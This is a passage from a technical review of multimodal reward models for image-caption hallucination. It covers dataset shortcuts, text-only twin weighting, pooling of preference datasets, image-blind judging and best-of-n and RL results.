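Here $p$ is the probability of response $y$ among the chosen responses, $q$ is its probability among the rejected ones, $\beta$ is a fixed scale and $C$ is a constant. The formula has no separate term for truth. With $\beta = 1$ and all else being equal, if remarks about the light are eight times as common in rejected responses as in chosen ones, such a remark lowers the score by $\log 8$, or about 2.1.

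Even small differences in length can have large effects. In the bank of edited captions, two thirds of the pairs have responses of exactly equal length, and in the rest the rejected response is about 5% shorter. A reward model with 2 billion parameters trained on such edits got 99.8% on the safety and bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, while one with 8 billion got only 18.7%. The paper attributes both results to length, since the correlation between length and score had opposite signs in the two models.

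Li and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up wording first because images contain far more detail and are harder to learn from. To test this, they let the model divide each image into more sub-images to capture finer detail. Accuracy within each dataset stayed the same. Transfer to other datasets generally improved, except for models trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. But going from six sub-images to twelve barely reduced Shortcut-Failure Degradation, so higher resolution alone doesn't solve the problem.

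### Training with a text-only twin

Li and colleagues' remedy is to find the pairs that wording alone doesn't settle, and give them more weight in training. It needs a second reward model, a text-only twin, and works as follows for each pair:

1. Two copies of the same starting model score both responses. The main model receives the image, and the twin doesn't.
2. Each model gets its own Bradley-Terry loss, $L$ for the main model and $L_t$ for the twin.
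3. The pair's weight is the twin's share of the total loss:

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

4. The main model learns from the weighted loss $wL$, with $w$ treated as a fixed number, while the twin learns from $L_t$.

After training, the developers discard the twin, so the finished reward model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Suppose the main model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one in each of two pairs, so its loss on each is 0.313. In the first pair, the twin also scores the chosen response higher, by 2 points. Its loss is 0.127, and the pair's weight is $0.127/(0.313 + 0.127) = 0.29$. In the second pair, the twin scores the rejected response 2 points higher. Its loss is 2.127, and the weight is $2.127/(0.313 + 2.127) = 0.87$. The second pair, in which the image presumably explains why the two models disagree, counts three times as much as the first.

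The weight depends on how the two models compare, so a pair that is easy from the text alone doesn't automatically get a low weight. If both models have a loss of 0.05, the weight is 0.5. In Li and colleagues' theory, weights should lie between 0.5, when the image adds nothing, and 1, when the image determines which response is better. Weights fall below 0.5 only when the main model does worse than the other model. A mislabelled pair that both models rank against its label also gets about 0.5, so this method should be less prone to favour labelling errors than one that selects hard pairs.

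With this training, average accuracy across the six transfers rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within a dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss is to be expected because the shortcuts work on pairs from the same dataset. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six transfers. This is consistent with the models relying less on shortcuts, but it would also fall if they improved on hard pairs for other reasons.

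The method also helped smaller versions of InternVL2. Transfer accuracy rose by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters, 6.8 with 4 billion and 10.4 with 8 billion.

These results are good evidence that the weighting improves transfer, but weaker evidence that it makes the model look at the image. Li and colleagues compared it only with unweighted training. If weights from a twin that sees the image worked equally well, the benefit would have little to do with text-only shortcuts. It would also help to test whether the improved models' accuracy on the other datasets drops when the image is removed.

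### Keeping shortcuts out of the data

A developer can also try to build pairs with fewer shortcuts. In *DT2IT-MRM*, one model, drawn at random from a pool of six, writes all the candidate responses to a prompt, so that differences in style are a poor guide to quality. GPT-5.2 then scores the responses using a reference answer, once together and once separately. The paper keeps a pair only if the same response scores higher both times. If all the candidates are poor, however, a proprietary model that sees the reference answer writes a better one, which can bring back a difference in style.

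Reward models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on equal numbers of pairs from older datasets. Across all questions in three benchmarks, accuracy was 78.9% against 72.7% for VLFeedback, and 78.5% against 73.2% for RLAIF-V. On one of the benchmarks, VL-RewardBench, RLAIF-V was slightly ahead, with 77.9% against 76.3%. RLAIF-V also takes both responses from one model, so a shared style can't explain the overall lead over it. More accurate labels or a better choice of prompts are more likely explanations.

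*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward model's design instead. Its model uses the image and the question to predict the three most relevant of 21 criteria, such as the location or number of objects. It then scores the response on each and combines the scores. This makes the result easier to inspect, but each score can still depend on wording. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, the model got 75.2%, while Skywork-VL Reward, an earlier model that gives a single score, got 79.8%.

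### Do prompted judges look?

Benchmark scores like these don't show whether a reward model used the image, because some judges do nearly as well on the benchmarks without it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested vision-language models that had instructions to compare two answers. These are four of their six judges, with the percentage of choices that matched human preferences:

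| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with → without image | VL-RewardBench, with → without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 65.5 | 61.1 → 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 64.9 | 56.3 → 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 62.5 | 59.5 → 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B | 59.0 → 60.0 | 48.8 → 46.3 |

Without the image, the first three judges lose 29% to 42% of their above-chance accuracy on VL-RewardBench, but only 6% to 18% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues' description of the judges as "nearly blind" is therefore too strong for VL-RewardBench.

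LLaVA 1.6-34B agreed with 94% of RLHF-V's labels when Amirloo and colleagues used it as a judge. They didn't test it without the image, so the wording of the responses may have helped it there too.

These judges were prompted rather than trained as reward models, so traces of editing in a preference dataset don't explain their behaviour. According to Zou and colleagues, they favour the answer that offers more detail and explanation. In one example, the question is what a park is called, but the picture doesn't show the name. One answer says so, and the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chooses the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answers that the name can't be determined.

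To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. This gap of 59 points may be exaggerated because GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and judged them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision also had gaps, of 41 and 53 points. Length explains only part of the preference, since GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the answers were nearly equal in length.

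The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference text, and compare the original answers with that text before choosing one. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per pair for one of the smaller judges.

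Other work also finds that text can sway judges when the picture stays the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the accompanying explanation. On average, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes cases where a judge accepts a false visual claim because it misreads the picture from cases where it reads the picture correctly but still doesn't penalise the claim. Training a 7B judge on responses with altered visual claims helped most when the paired responses differed only in those claims.

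*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 judges score responses from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with the same text but a black or unrelated image. The table shows how far the scores fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5, for example, gives $(9-5)/(9-1) = 0.5$.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
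| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |

At these rates, a response that scores 9 with its own picture would score about 1.4 from Gemini 3 Pro with an unrelated picture, and about 6.6 from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did check the response against the question, since its scores fell all the way (1.0) with an unrelated question. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because scores from the 8B Qwen3-VL model changed more than those from the 72B Qwen2.5-VL model.

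A mismatch is also easy to detect when the picture has nothing to do with the caption. A reward model that penalises a caption about oranges when the picture shows a parking meter may still fail to penalise a caption that mentions a banana that isn't on the table.

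## Does pooling differently built datasets remove one-sided preferences?

A reward model trained on POVID seems to favour unedited text, and one trained on RLHF-V seems to favour edited text. Training one reward model on both datasets should make either preference less useful, because each is wrong for part of the pool. Amirloo and colleagues trained such a model, and it judges new pairs from both datasets fairly well. That doesn't prove it learned to check captions against the image. Developers now use much larger pools, but experiments on those pools mostly vary other things, such as size and subject matter.

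### Training on POVID and RLHF-V together

These are the percentages of held-out pairs that the reward models ranked correctly, with the single-dataset results for comparison:

| Base model | Training pairs | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| | RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| | Both | 98 | 76 | 53 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
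| | Both | 97 | 68 | 63 |

With LLaVA-1.5, adding RLHF-V to the POVID training data raises accuracy on RLHF-V from 24% to 76% and lowers accuracy on POVID by only one point. But a model trained only on RLHF-V, the smaller dataset, gets 86% on it, 10 points more than the pooled model. With LLaVA 1.6, pooling raises accuracy on RLHF-V from 34% to 68%. It is a little surprising that the stronger base model scores lower after pooling, since it should be better at checking captions against images.

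Amirloo and colleagues conclude that the pooled models learned "a more balanced objective", but the scores on POVID and RLHF-V don't measure transfer because the pooled models trained on pairs from both. VLFeedback is the only test on pairs built in an unfamiliar way. Adding RLHF-V to POVID made little difference there, changing accuracy from 56% to 53% with LLaVA-1.5 and from 59% to 63% with LLaVA-1.6.

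### How far pooling weakens the preference

The edited text is the rejected response in all 17,000 POVID pairs and the chosen response in all 5,700 RLHF-V pairs. If the researchers pooled both datasets in full, always rejecting the edited text gives the correct preference for 17,000 of the 22,700 pairs, or 75%.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows how strongly a reward model would adopt such a rule. Suppose the score depends only on editing, and edited text scores $w$ points lower than unedited text. The average loss on the pool is

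$$L(w) = -0.75 \log \sigma(w) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-w)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when $\sigma(w) = 0.75$, so $w$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A model that ignores editing has a loss of 0.69. On POVID alone, the loss would keep falling towards zero as $w$ grew. Pooling therefore limits the penalty for edited text but doesn't remove it.

In the oranges example, an annotator's correction would start 1.1 points behind the original caption with the banana. The correction can still win if the model reads the image well enough. Suppose its reading favours the faithful caption in 70% of pairs, regardless of which caption contains the edits. The best weight for this evidence is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points, which is too little to overcome the 1.1. The model would follow the editing rule every time and get 100% on POVID and 0% on RLHF-V. If its reading were right in 80% of pairs, the weight would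 be 1.39 points, enough for the model to follow the image every time and get 80% on both datasets.

With equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, the editing rule would be right half the time and the best value of $w$ would be zero. Even the model that reads the image correctly in 70% of pairs would then follow the image. Developers could achieve this without discarding POVID pairs by giving each RLHF-V pair three times the weight in the loss.

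Pooling also weakens the length rule but does not eliminate it. By the counts given earlier, choosing the shorter response matches the preference label in about 59% of the pooled pairs, compared with 68.5% in POVID alone.

Pooling datasets can weaken a one-sided preference only if some of the pooled data contradicts it. Amirloo and colleagues also combined POVID's GPT-4V errors with errors that the model made during training with most of the image hidden. They used both as rejected responses for the same prompts and averaged the two DPO losses. The chosen response was always the unedited reference, so nothing in the combined data countered a preference for unedited text. The trained model scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench-V, slightly less than with either kind of error alone. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a second source of errors reduces hallucination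 further.

### Has the pooled model learned to check captions?

A simple preference for unedited text can't explain 76% on RLHF-V. The pooled model might have used the image while keeping some bias against edited text. It would then get a POVID pair wrong only if its interpretation of the image strongly favoured the wrong response, and get an RLHF-V pair right only if that interpretation strongly favoured the correction. This would produce a very high score on POVID and a lower one on RLHF-V, as in the table.

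But VLFeedback contains no edited responses, so any remaining bias against edits should not lower the LLaVA-1.5 model's score there. If its pairs were as easy to judge as those in the other datasets, the model should score between 76% and 98%, but it scores 53%. VLFeedback's labels also depend on helpfulness, which must account for part of the gap. Still, LLaVA 1.6-7B matched 79% of these labels when prompted as a judge, without any preference training.

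Alternatively, the pooled model might recognise which dataset a pair comes from and apply a different rule to each. POVID's original texts come from LLaVA's instruction data, while many of RLHF-V's come from Muffin. A reward model could penalise edits to LLaVA-style text and reward edits to Muffin-style text. It could also learn to distinguish GPT-4V's edits from people's. A model using either strategy could score highly on both datasets without the image, but would score about 50% on VLFeedback. In tests by Li, Wen and colleagues, text-only reward models trained on each dataset separately scored even higher, so scores of 98% and 76% are no evidence that a model uses the image.

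The 53% for LLaVA-1.5 fits the idea of separate rules well. The 63% for LLaVA-1.6 fits it less well, although training on POVID alone already gave 59%.

An experiment could separate these explanations by exchanging the two procedures. Researchers would insert errors into captions from Muffin and repair errors in captions from LLaVA, then test the existing pooled model on the new pairs. People and GPT-4V would each make half the edits of both kinds, so that the editor's identity doesn't reveal the answer. The explanations predict different results:

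| What the pooled model does | Errors inserted into Muffin's captions | Errors repaired in LLaVA's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the image | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Checks the image but dislikes edits | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Applies a separate rule to each writer's style | Far below 50% | Far below 50% |
| Applies a separate rule to each editor | About 50% | About 50% |

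This test would still be needed if the pool contained equal amounts of POVID and RLHF-V data. A single rule about editing would then be useless, but separate rules for the two datasets would work as well as before.

### Large pools rarely contain opposite edits

More recent pools are much larger, but they weren't designed to balance one kind of edit against another. Chen and colleagues, whose reward model scores responses on separate criteria, started with 414,200 pairs from seven datasets. GPT-4V or other models labelled three of them (VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and the safety dataset SPA-VL). The other four (RLHF-V, MM-RLHF, VisionArena and WildVision) mainly contain preferences that people gave or checked.

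This pool includes RLHF-V but not POVID. RLHF-V's 5,700 pairs would make up only 1.4% of the total, so a preference for edited text would help with very few pairs. But the other pairs don't necessarily discourage that preference. If neither response in a pair contains edits, a term for editing is zero for both and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training on that pair neither strengthens nor weakens the preference.

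In practice, a reward model probably detects something less specific than editing, such as unusual wording, which also varies between unedited responses. Adding ranked pairs can then strengthen or weaken the preference, depending on which responses the labellers chose, so it is a less dependable remedy than adding pairs with the opposite edit.

Chen and colleagues also filtered the pool by having three large vision-language models compare the responses in every pair. They kept a pair only if all three models agreed with the original label, which left 321,300 pairs, or 77.6%. The filter should remove many wrong labels, but it doesn't remove the traces of editing in correctly labelled RLHF-V pairs. It could also add a bias because, as described earlier, prompted judges tend to prefer the more informative answer even when people don't. If all three judges share this tendency, the filter will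 remove pairs in which people rightly preferred a plainer answer.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 317,000 pairs covering written answers, generated images and generated videos. About 161,000 of them concern written answers to questions about images, and roughly 99,000 of those come from RLAIF-V or build on it. The pool therefore covers many tasks, but its ways of teaching a model to recognise hallucination are less varied. It contains neither POVID nor RLHF-V.

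Part of this pool deals with one-sided preferences differently. Each of its 69,000 pairs comes with a stated preference, from GPT-4o or an existing source of criteria, and the label marks the response that satisfies it. A short caption of the oranges might win if the stated preference is for brevity and lose if it is for detail, so a reward model that always favours long captions can't get both right. Jin and colleagues report that this training is crucial for adapting to what a user asks for. But it doesn't directly teach a model to find the false banana, because a caption can satisfy a request for detail and still be wrong.

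### Does a pool beat its best component?

The most useful comparison is in *BaseReward*, which trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on individual datasets and then on seven of them together. One of the seven mixes MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and was built for an earlier reward model, R1-Reward. Four of the seven contain only text. The table gives percent accuracy on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, two categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and all of MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

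| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination | Safety and bias | Visual questions | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 72.4 |
| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward mixture | 200,000 | 78.4 | 38.2 | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 60.4 | 94.7 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 57.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 63,000 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 |
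| Other text sources | 63,000 | 61.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| All seven | 2.8 million | 92.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 91.8 |

Training on all seven datasets didn't improve hallucination detection. The pooled model scores 92.2%, about the same as a model trained only on RLAIF-V, which has 3% as many pairs, and slightly below one trained only on MMPR. Pooling does help where a single dataset is weak. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the MMPR model scores only 64.1%, while the pooled model scores 91.8%. Much of this gain presumably comes from the R1-Reward mixture, which includes training data from the same project as that benchmark and gives 89.4% by itself.

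Mixing datasets doesn't guarantee a balanced reward model, as the safety column shows. The R1-Reward mixture combines rankings with human corrections, yet the model trained on it gets only 38.2% of the safety and bias questions right, well below chance. The model trained on the full pool gets 81.5%, while the one trained only on MMPR, which makes up about 70% of the pool, gets 97.7%. As in the editing example, a majority of useful pairs can reduce a harmful preference without removing all of its effects.

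*BaseReward* also leaves out datasets that brought little or no benefit on its benchmarks, then reports the pooled model's results on the same benchmarks, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic. Some of these omissions were clearly sensible. OmniAlign-V, with 120,000 pairs, gave 30.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, and the smaller MMIF gave 37.0%. But Jin and colleagues' pool includes 50,000 OmniAlign-V pairs, so developers don't agree on which data to exclude.

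Small differences in the hallucination column, such as the three-point gap between MMPR and the full pool, may be due to chance. In a separate experiment, *BaseReward* varied the number of layers that turn the model's features into a score, keeping the designs otherwise similar. Accuracy on the hallucination questions was 79.7% with two layers, 67.2% with three, 63.4% with four and 73.2% with five. The lack of a clear trend suggests that training runs can differ considerably for reasons unrelated to the data.

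The scores above 90% may also partly reflect similarity between RLAIF-V's pairs and VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions. If so, they are weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of response. Yet Chen and colleagues' reward model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got only 75.2% on these questions after training on a filtered pool that includes RLAIF-V. The two studies used different training settings and reward model designs, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone. The result does show that adding more datasets doesn't make up for poor choices of training settings or model design.

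### Separating variety from size and base model

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the benefit of varied training data. They trained a vision-language model, UnifiedReward, to compare two outputs or grade one. Its 236,000 training examples cover four tasks: judging answers about images, answers about videos, generated images and generated videos.

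A version of the model trained only on the 50,000 examples of answers about images scored 47.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the version trained on the full mixture of 236,000 examples. When the researchers repeated the 50,000 examples until training took as many steps as for the full mixture, accuracy rose only to 49.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full mixture's gain doesn't come merely from more data or longer training. Their test rules out longer training as the explanation, but not more data, because it repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones.

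Another of their experiments, which trained a model on a balanced mixture of 10,000 examples of each task, provides better evidence. The model scored 58.1%, almost 11 points more than the one trained only on answers about images, even though it had fewer examples in total and a fifth as many of that task. Variety across tasks therefore seems to help even without extra data. However, mixing tasks is different from combining correction with corruption, and the improvement may come from better general judgement rather than from fewer one-sided preferences.

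In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 examples of generated videos while increasing each of the other tasks from 10,000 to 30,000, so they made up a smaller share of the pool. Accuracy at judging generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, then rose to 72.9% when that task also had 30,000 examples. The drop is much smaller than the 10 points LLaVA-1.5 lost on RLHF-V through pooling, perhaps because judging videos doesn't directly contradict the other tasks.

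The table shows these results alongside comparisons from the other studies. All figures are accuracy on VL-RewardBench and are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different models and settings.

| What the researchers changed | What they kept the same | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| More training steps on answers about images | Examples and base model | 47.4 → 49.0 |
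| 50,000 examples of one task to 40,000 examples of four | Base model | 47.4 → 58.1 |
| 200,000 pairs to 321,300 from one filtered pool | Mixture, base model and design | 70.8 → 73.1 |
| 300,000 UltraFeedback pairs to the 63,000 clearest | Text source and base model | 57.1 → 56.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UnifiedReward's training data | 66.1 → 77.7 |
| One overall score to scores on 21 criteria | 200,000 pairs and base model | 64.6 → 70.8 |

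Dataset size made the least difference in these comparisons, much less than the base model or the variety of tasks. Cutting the UltraFeedback data by almost 80% lowered scores by only one point, presumably because the researchers kept the pairs with the largest difference in quality. Adding 60% more pairs from Chen and colleagues' pool raised scores by two points.

None of the rows isolates the effect of filtering by judges, because Chen and colleagues' comparisons all use filtered pairs. The rows also don't isolate the effect of varied construction. That would require comparing two pools of equal size, with the same images and prompts, where one contains only corrections and the other contains equal numbers of corrections and corruptions.

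These are overall scores because UnifiedReward's hallucination results are uncertain. Wang and colleagues report 78.4% on hallucination and 60.6% on general questions for their LLaVA-based model. Chen and colleagues list UnifiedReward at 58.6% on hallucination and 76.2% on general questions. One paper appears to have swapped the two columns.

### Adding preference data without images

Text-only pairs are plentiful and can broaden a pool without the need to collect images. In *BaseReward*, though, reward models trained on just one of the four text datasets scored only 57.6% to 62.6% on hallucination questions, compared with 92.4% for RLAIF-V. All four text datasets beat RLAIF-V on visual questions, and Tulu-3 reached 94.7% on safety and bias. Text pairs can evidently teach a reward model to recognise a good answer in general, but they give it little practice at checking whether the objects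 an answer mentions are in the image.

These results come from training on each dataset separately. They don't show how much the text pairs contribute to the full pool, because the reported comparisons don't include the same pool without text. *BaseReward* reports that adding multimodal pairs to the four text datasets didn't improve accuracy on two text-only benchmarks.

Developers can combine trained reward models instead of pooling their data. *BaseReward* averaged the scores of two models, one based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one on InternVL3-8B, both trained on the seven datasets. Each model got 79.9% on VL-RewardBench, and their averaged scores got 83.4%, so some of their errors must differ. On Multimodal RewardBench, averaging gave 71.5%, slightly below the better model's 72.6%.

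Adding a third reward model, trained only on text, raised the average on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. None of the reported multimodal results changed, presumably because this model scored only the text tasks.

Averaging works best when models make unrelated mistakes. Two models trained on the same pool may share a one-sided preference, and averaging their scores would preserve it. Averaging the scores of a POVID model and an RLHF-V model would partly cancel their opposite preferences, but the stronger preference would still determine the result whenever neither model had useful evidence from the image.

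## Do better reward models produce less hallucination when they are used?

Accuracy on labelled pairs measures how well a reward model compares two given responses. Best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring responses, so they can make a rare hallucination common if the reward model scores it highly. Suppose 2% of a model's captions of the oranges describe a label on the bowl that isn't there, and the reward model gives these captions its highest scores. Only 4% of random pairs contain exactly one such caption, so the reward model could still rank 96% of pairs correctly. But a sample of 64 captions contains at least one of them 73% of the time, and best-of-$n$ selection would then choose one.

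Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it changes the model that writes the captions. If captions with an invented label score well, the model writes more of them and may then produce variations that score even higher.

### Reinforcement learning with two reward models

Amirloo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6-7B, with one reward model trained on POVID and another on VLFeedback. They trained with two algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), using POVID's prompts and images in every run. RLOO samples four responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the average of the other three. If the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first response scores 1.33 above the average of the others, so training makes it more likely.

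With the POVID-trained reward model, the responses collapsed and training was unstable under both algorithms. With the VLFeedback-trained one, training was stable:

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| DPO on POVID's pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 73.48 |
| PPO, VLFeedback reward model | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 67.19 |
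| RLOO, VLFeedback reward model | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 64.57 |

PPO matches plain DPO on MMHal-Bench-V and is slightly better on LLaVA-Bench, but its recall is six points lower. RLOO doesn't reduce hallucination on MMHal-Bench-V. Since DPO is also simpler, these results give little reason to prefer reinforcement learning here.

Amirloo and colleagues also found that models that ended training with a higher reward were no better than models with a lower reward and a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Runs with a stronger KL penalty did better on the benchmarks. One would expect this if the reward model overrates some responses.

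### Why POVID's pairs work in DPO

Oddly, the same POVID pairs improve a model through DPO but make reinforcement learning collapse. Amirloo and colleagues suggest two reasons why VLFeedback is better for reward models: it is larger, and it ranks responses sampled from models, whereas the two responses in a POVID pair differ only slightly.

Dataset size is the weaker explanation, because a much smaller version of VLFeedback transferred almost as well in the tests on InternVL2. However, nobody has repeated the reinforcement learning with the smaller set.

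The second explanation fits the transfer results. The POVID-trained reward model was only a little better than chance on VLFeedback's pairs, in which both responses are unedited. If it has mainly learned to prefer unedited text, it has little basis for choosing between two unedited captions, and its scores may depend on incidental wording. The same problem would arise during reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores unedited responses from the model being trained.

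DPO compares two fixed texts and never has to score a new response. The texts are mostly the same, so much of the training signal comes from the words that GPT-4V changed, such as "oranges" versus "oranges and bananas". The model may also learn to avoid GPT-4V's phrasing, but this probably does little harm because the model would rarely have used it anyway.

The amount of training could also matter. If both reward models were trained for the reported 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, the POVID model was trained on each pair about 7.5 times and the VLFeedback model about 1.6 times. Repeated training on pairs that are easy to separate can push their scores very far apart. But Amirloo and colleagues rescaled the rewards for RLOO to a standard range, so large scores alone can't explain why RLOO failed.

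They don't report any reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on RLHF-V alone, or on POVID and RLHF-V together. So it is unknown whether the pooled model, which performed fairly well on both datasets, would have been any more useful.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Selection is an easier test, because every candidate is an ordinary answer from an unchanged model. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4o graded the results on three benchmarks. The table compares standard reward models with ones given shortcut-aware training, which puts more weight on pairs that a text-only model can't judge. The accuracy columns are for the standard models.

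| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on own dataset | Average accuracy on the other two | MMHal-Bench-V, standard → shortcut-aware | LLaVA-Bench, standard → shortcut-aware | MM-Vet, standard → shortcut-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 3.26 | 73.3 | 43.4 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 79.3 | 3.70 → 3.74 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 49.0 → 50.2 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 53.9 | 3.43 → 3.71 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
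| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 71.3 | 3.55 → 3.61 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 39.9 → 44.5 |

All six reward models improve the MMHal-Bench-V score, even the standard POVID one, whose accuracy on the other datasets is close to chance. It still ranks 60% of VLFeedback's pairs correctly, and this small advantage can add up over 64 candidates.

Selection sometimes makes answers worse in other ways. The standard POVID reward model lowers the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6, and the standard RLHF-V one lowers the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. DPO on RLHF-V's pairs similarly reduced LLaVA's hallucinations but lowered its scores on general tests. With shortcut-aware training, every score is above the baseline.

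For POVID, shortcut-aware training raises the MMHal-Bench-V score by 0.28, or about 27 points in total over the 96 questions. For VLFeedback, the gain is 0.04, or about four points in total, which could come from a single changed grade.

The three standard reward models rank in the same order on MMHal-Bench-V as they do by accuracy on the other datasets. POVID has the highest accuracy on its own dataset but the smallest gain on MMHal-Bench-V. This suggests that transfer tests are a better guide to usefulness, but with only three reward models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

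Li and colleagues also estimated the results for smaller values of $n$ by averaging over every possible subset of the 64 answers. The answer with the $k$-th highest reward is the best of a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{64-k}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{64}{n}$$

With $n=1$, every answer counts equally. With $n=2$, the top answer has a weight of 1/32, and with $n=64$ only the top answer counts. If the average grade falls as $n$ grows, the answers the reward model ranks highest are worse than those it ranks slightly lower. Li and colleagues report that the shortcut-aware reward models were more robust to this problem.

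### An early test with other models' captions

The idea of selecting captions with a hallucination detector predates the two studies above. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 labelled image descriptions. InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators marked each part of a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" (subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the mood of a street) or unsure.

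M-HalDetect contains no preference pairs. The researchers trained a copy of InstructBLIP to classify each sentence, then scored a description of $m$ sentences by

$$s = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the estimated probability that sentence $j$ contains no hallucination. Lower is better. If the two sentences of the faithful caption have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, it scores 0.08. If the sentence about the banana has a probability of 0.20, that caption scores 0.83. Averaging has a weakness, though. Adding two safe sentences with probabilities of 0.98 improves the banana caption's score to 0.43, although the banana is still there.

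The first version of the reward model had only two classes, accurate and inaccurate, and counted analysis as accurate. It detected hallucinations but scored analysis very highly, so selection would have favoured captions with more opinion and less description. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used a version with analysis as a third class. This version was less accurate on unseen sentences (71.4% versus 79.2%), but only because it had three classes to tell apart. When they merged its accurate and analysis classes, it did about as well as the first version.

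To test selection, people marked the errors in descriptions of 50 other COCO images. The hallucination rate is the share of words marked inaccurate, excluding analysis.

| Writer | Without selection | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 29% | 18% | 13% |
| LLaVA | 19.5% | 16.6% | – |
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.4% | 29.3% | – |

Selecting from 64 descriptions reduces InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 55%. With 16 descriptions, the rate falls by 15% for LLaVA, 38% for InstructBLIP and 44% for mPLUG-Owl. The mPLUG-Owl figure is calculated from the paper's own table, although the paper reports a fall of 57%. LLaVA's small gain could be due to chance, since there were only 50 images.

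This is good evidence that a reward model can judge text from writers it wasn't trained on. Transfer from POVID to RLHF-V is a different test, because here the images still came from COCO, the prompts came from the same set, and the annotators followed the same labelling instructions. The training descriptions were also unedited, so the reward model had no traces of editing to learn.

Gunjal and colleagues also used the labels to train InstructBLIP directly, with a variant of DPO that needs no pairs. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log\sigma(-\beta r)$ for an inaccurate one, where $r$ is the logarithm of the segment's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. This lowered the hallucination rate to 17%, about the same as choosing from 16 descriptions, but without the extra computation for each answer.

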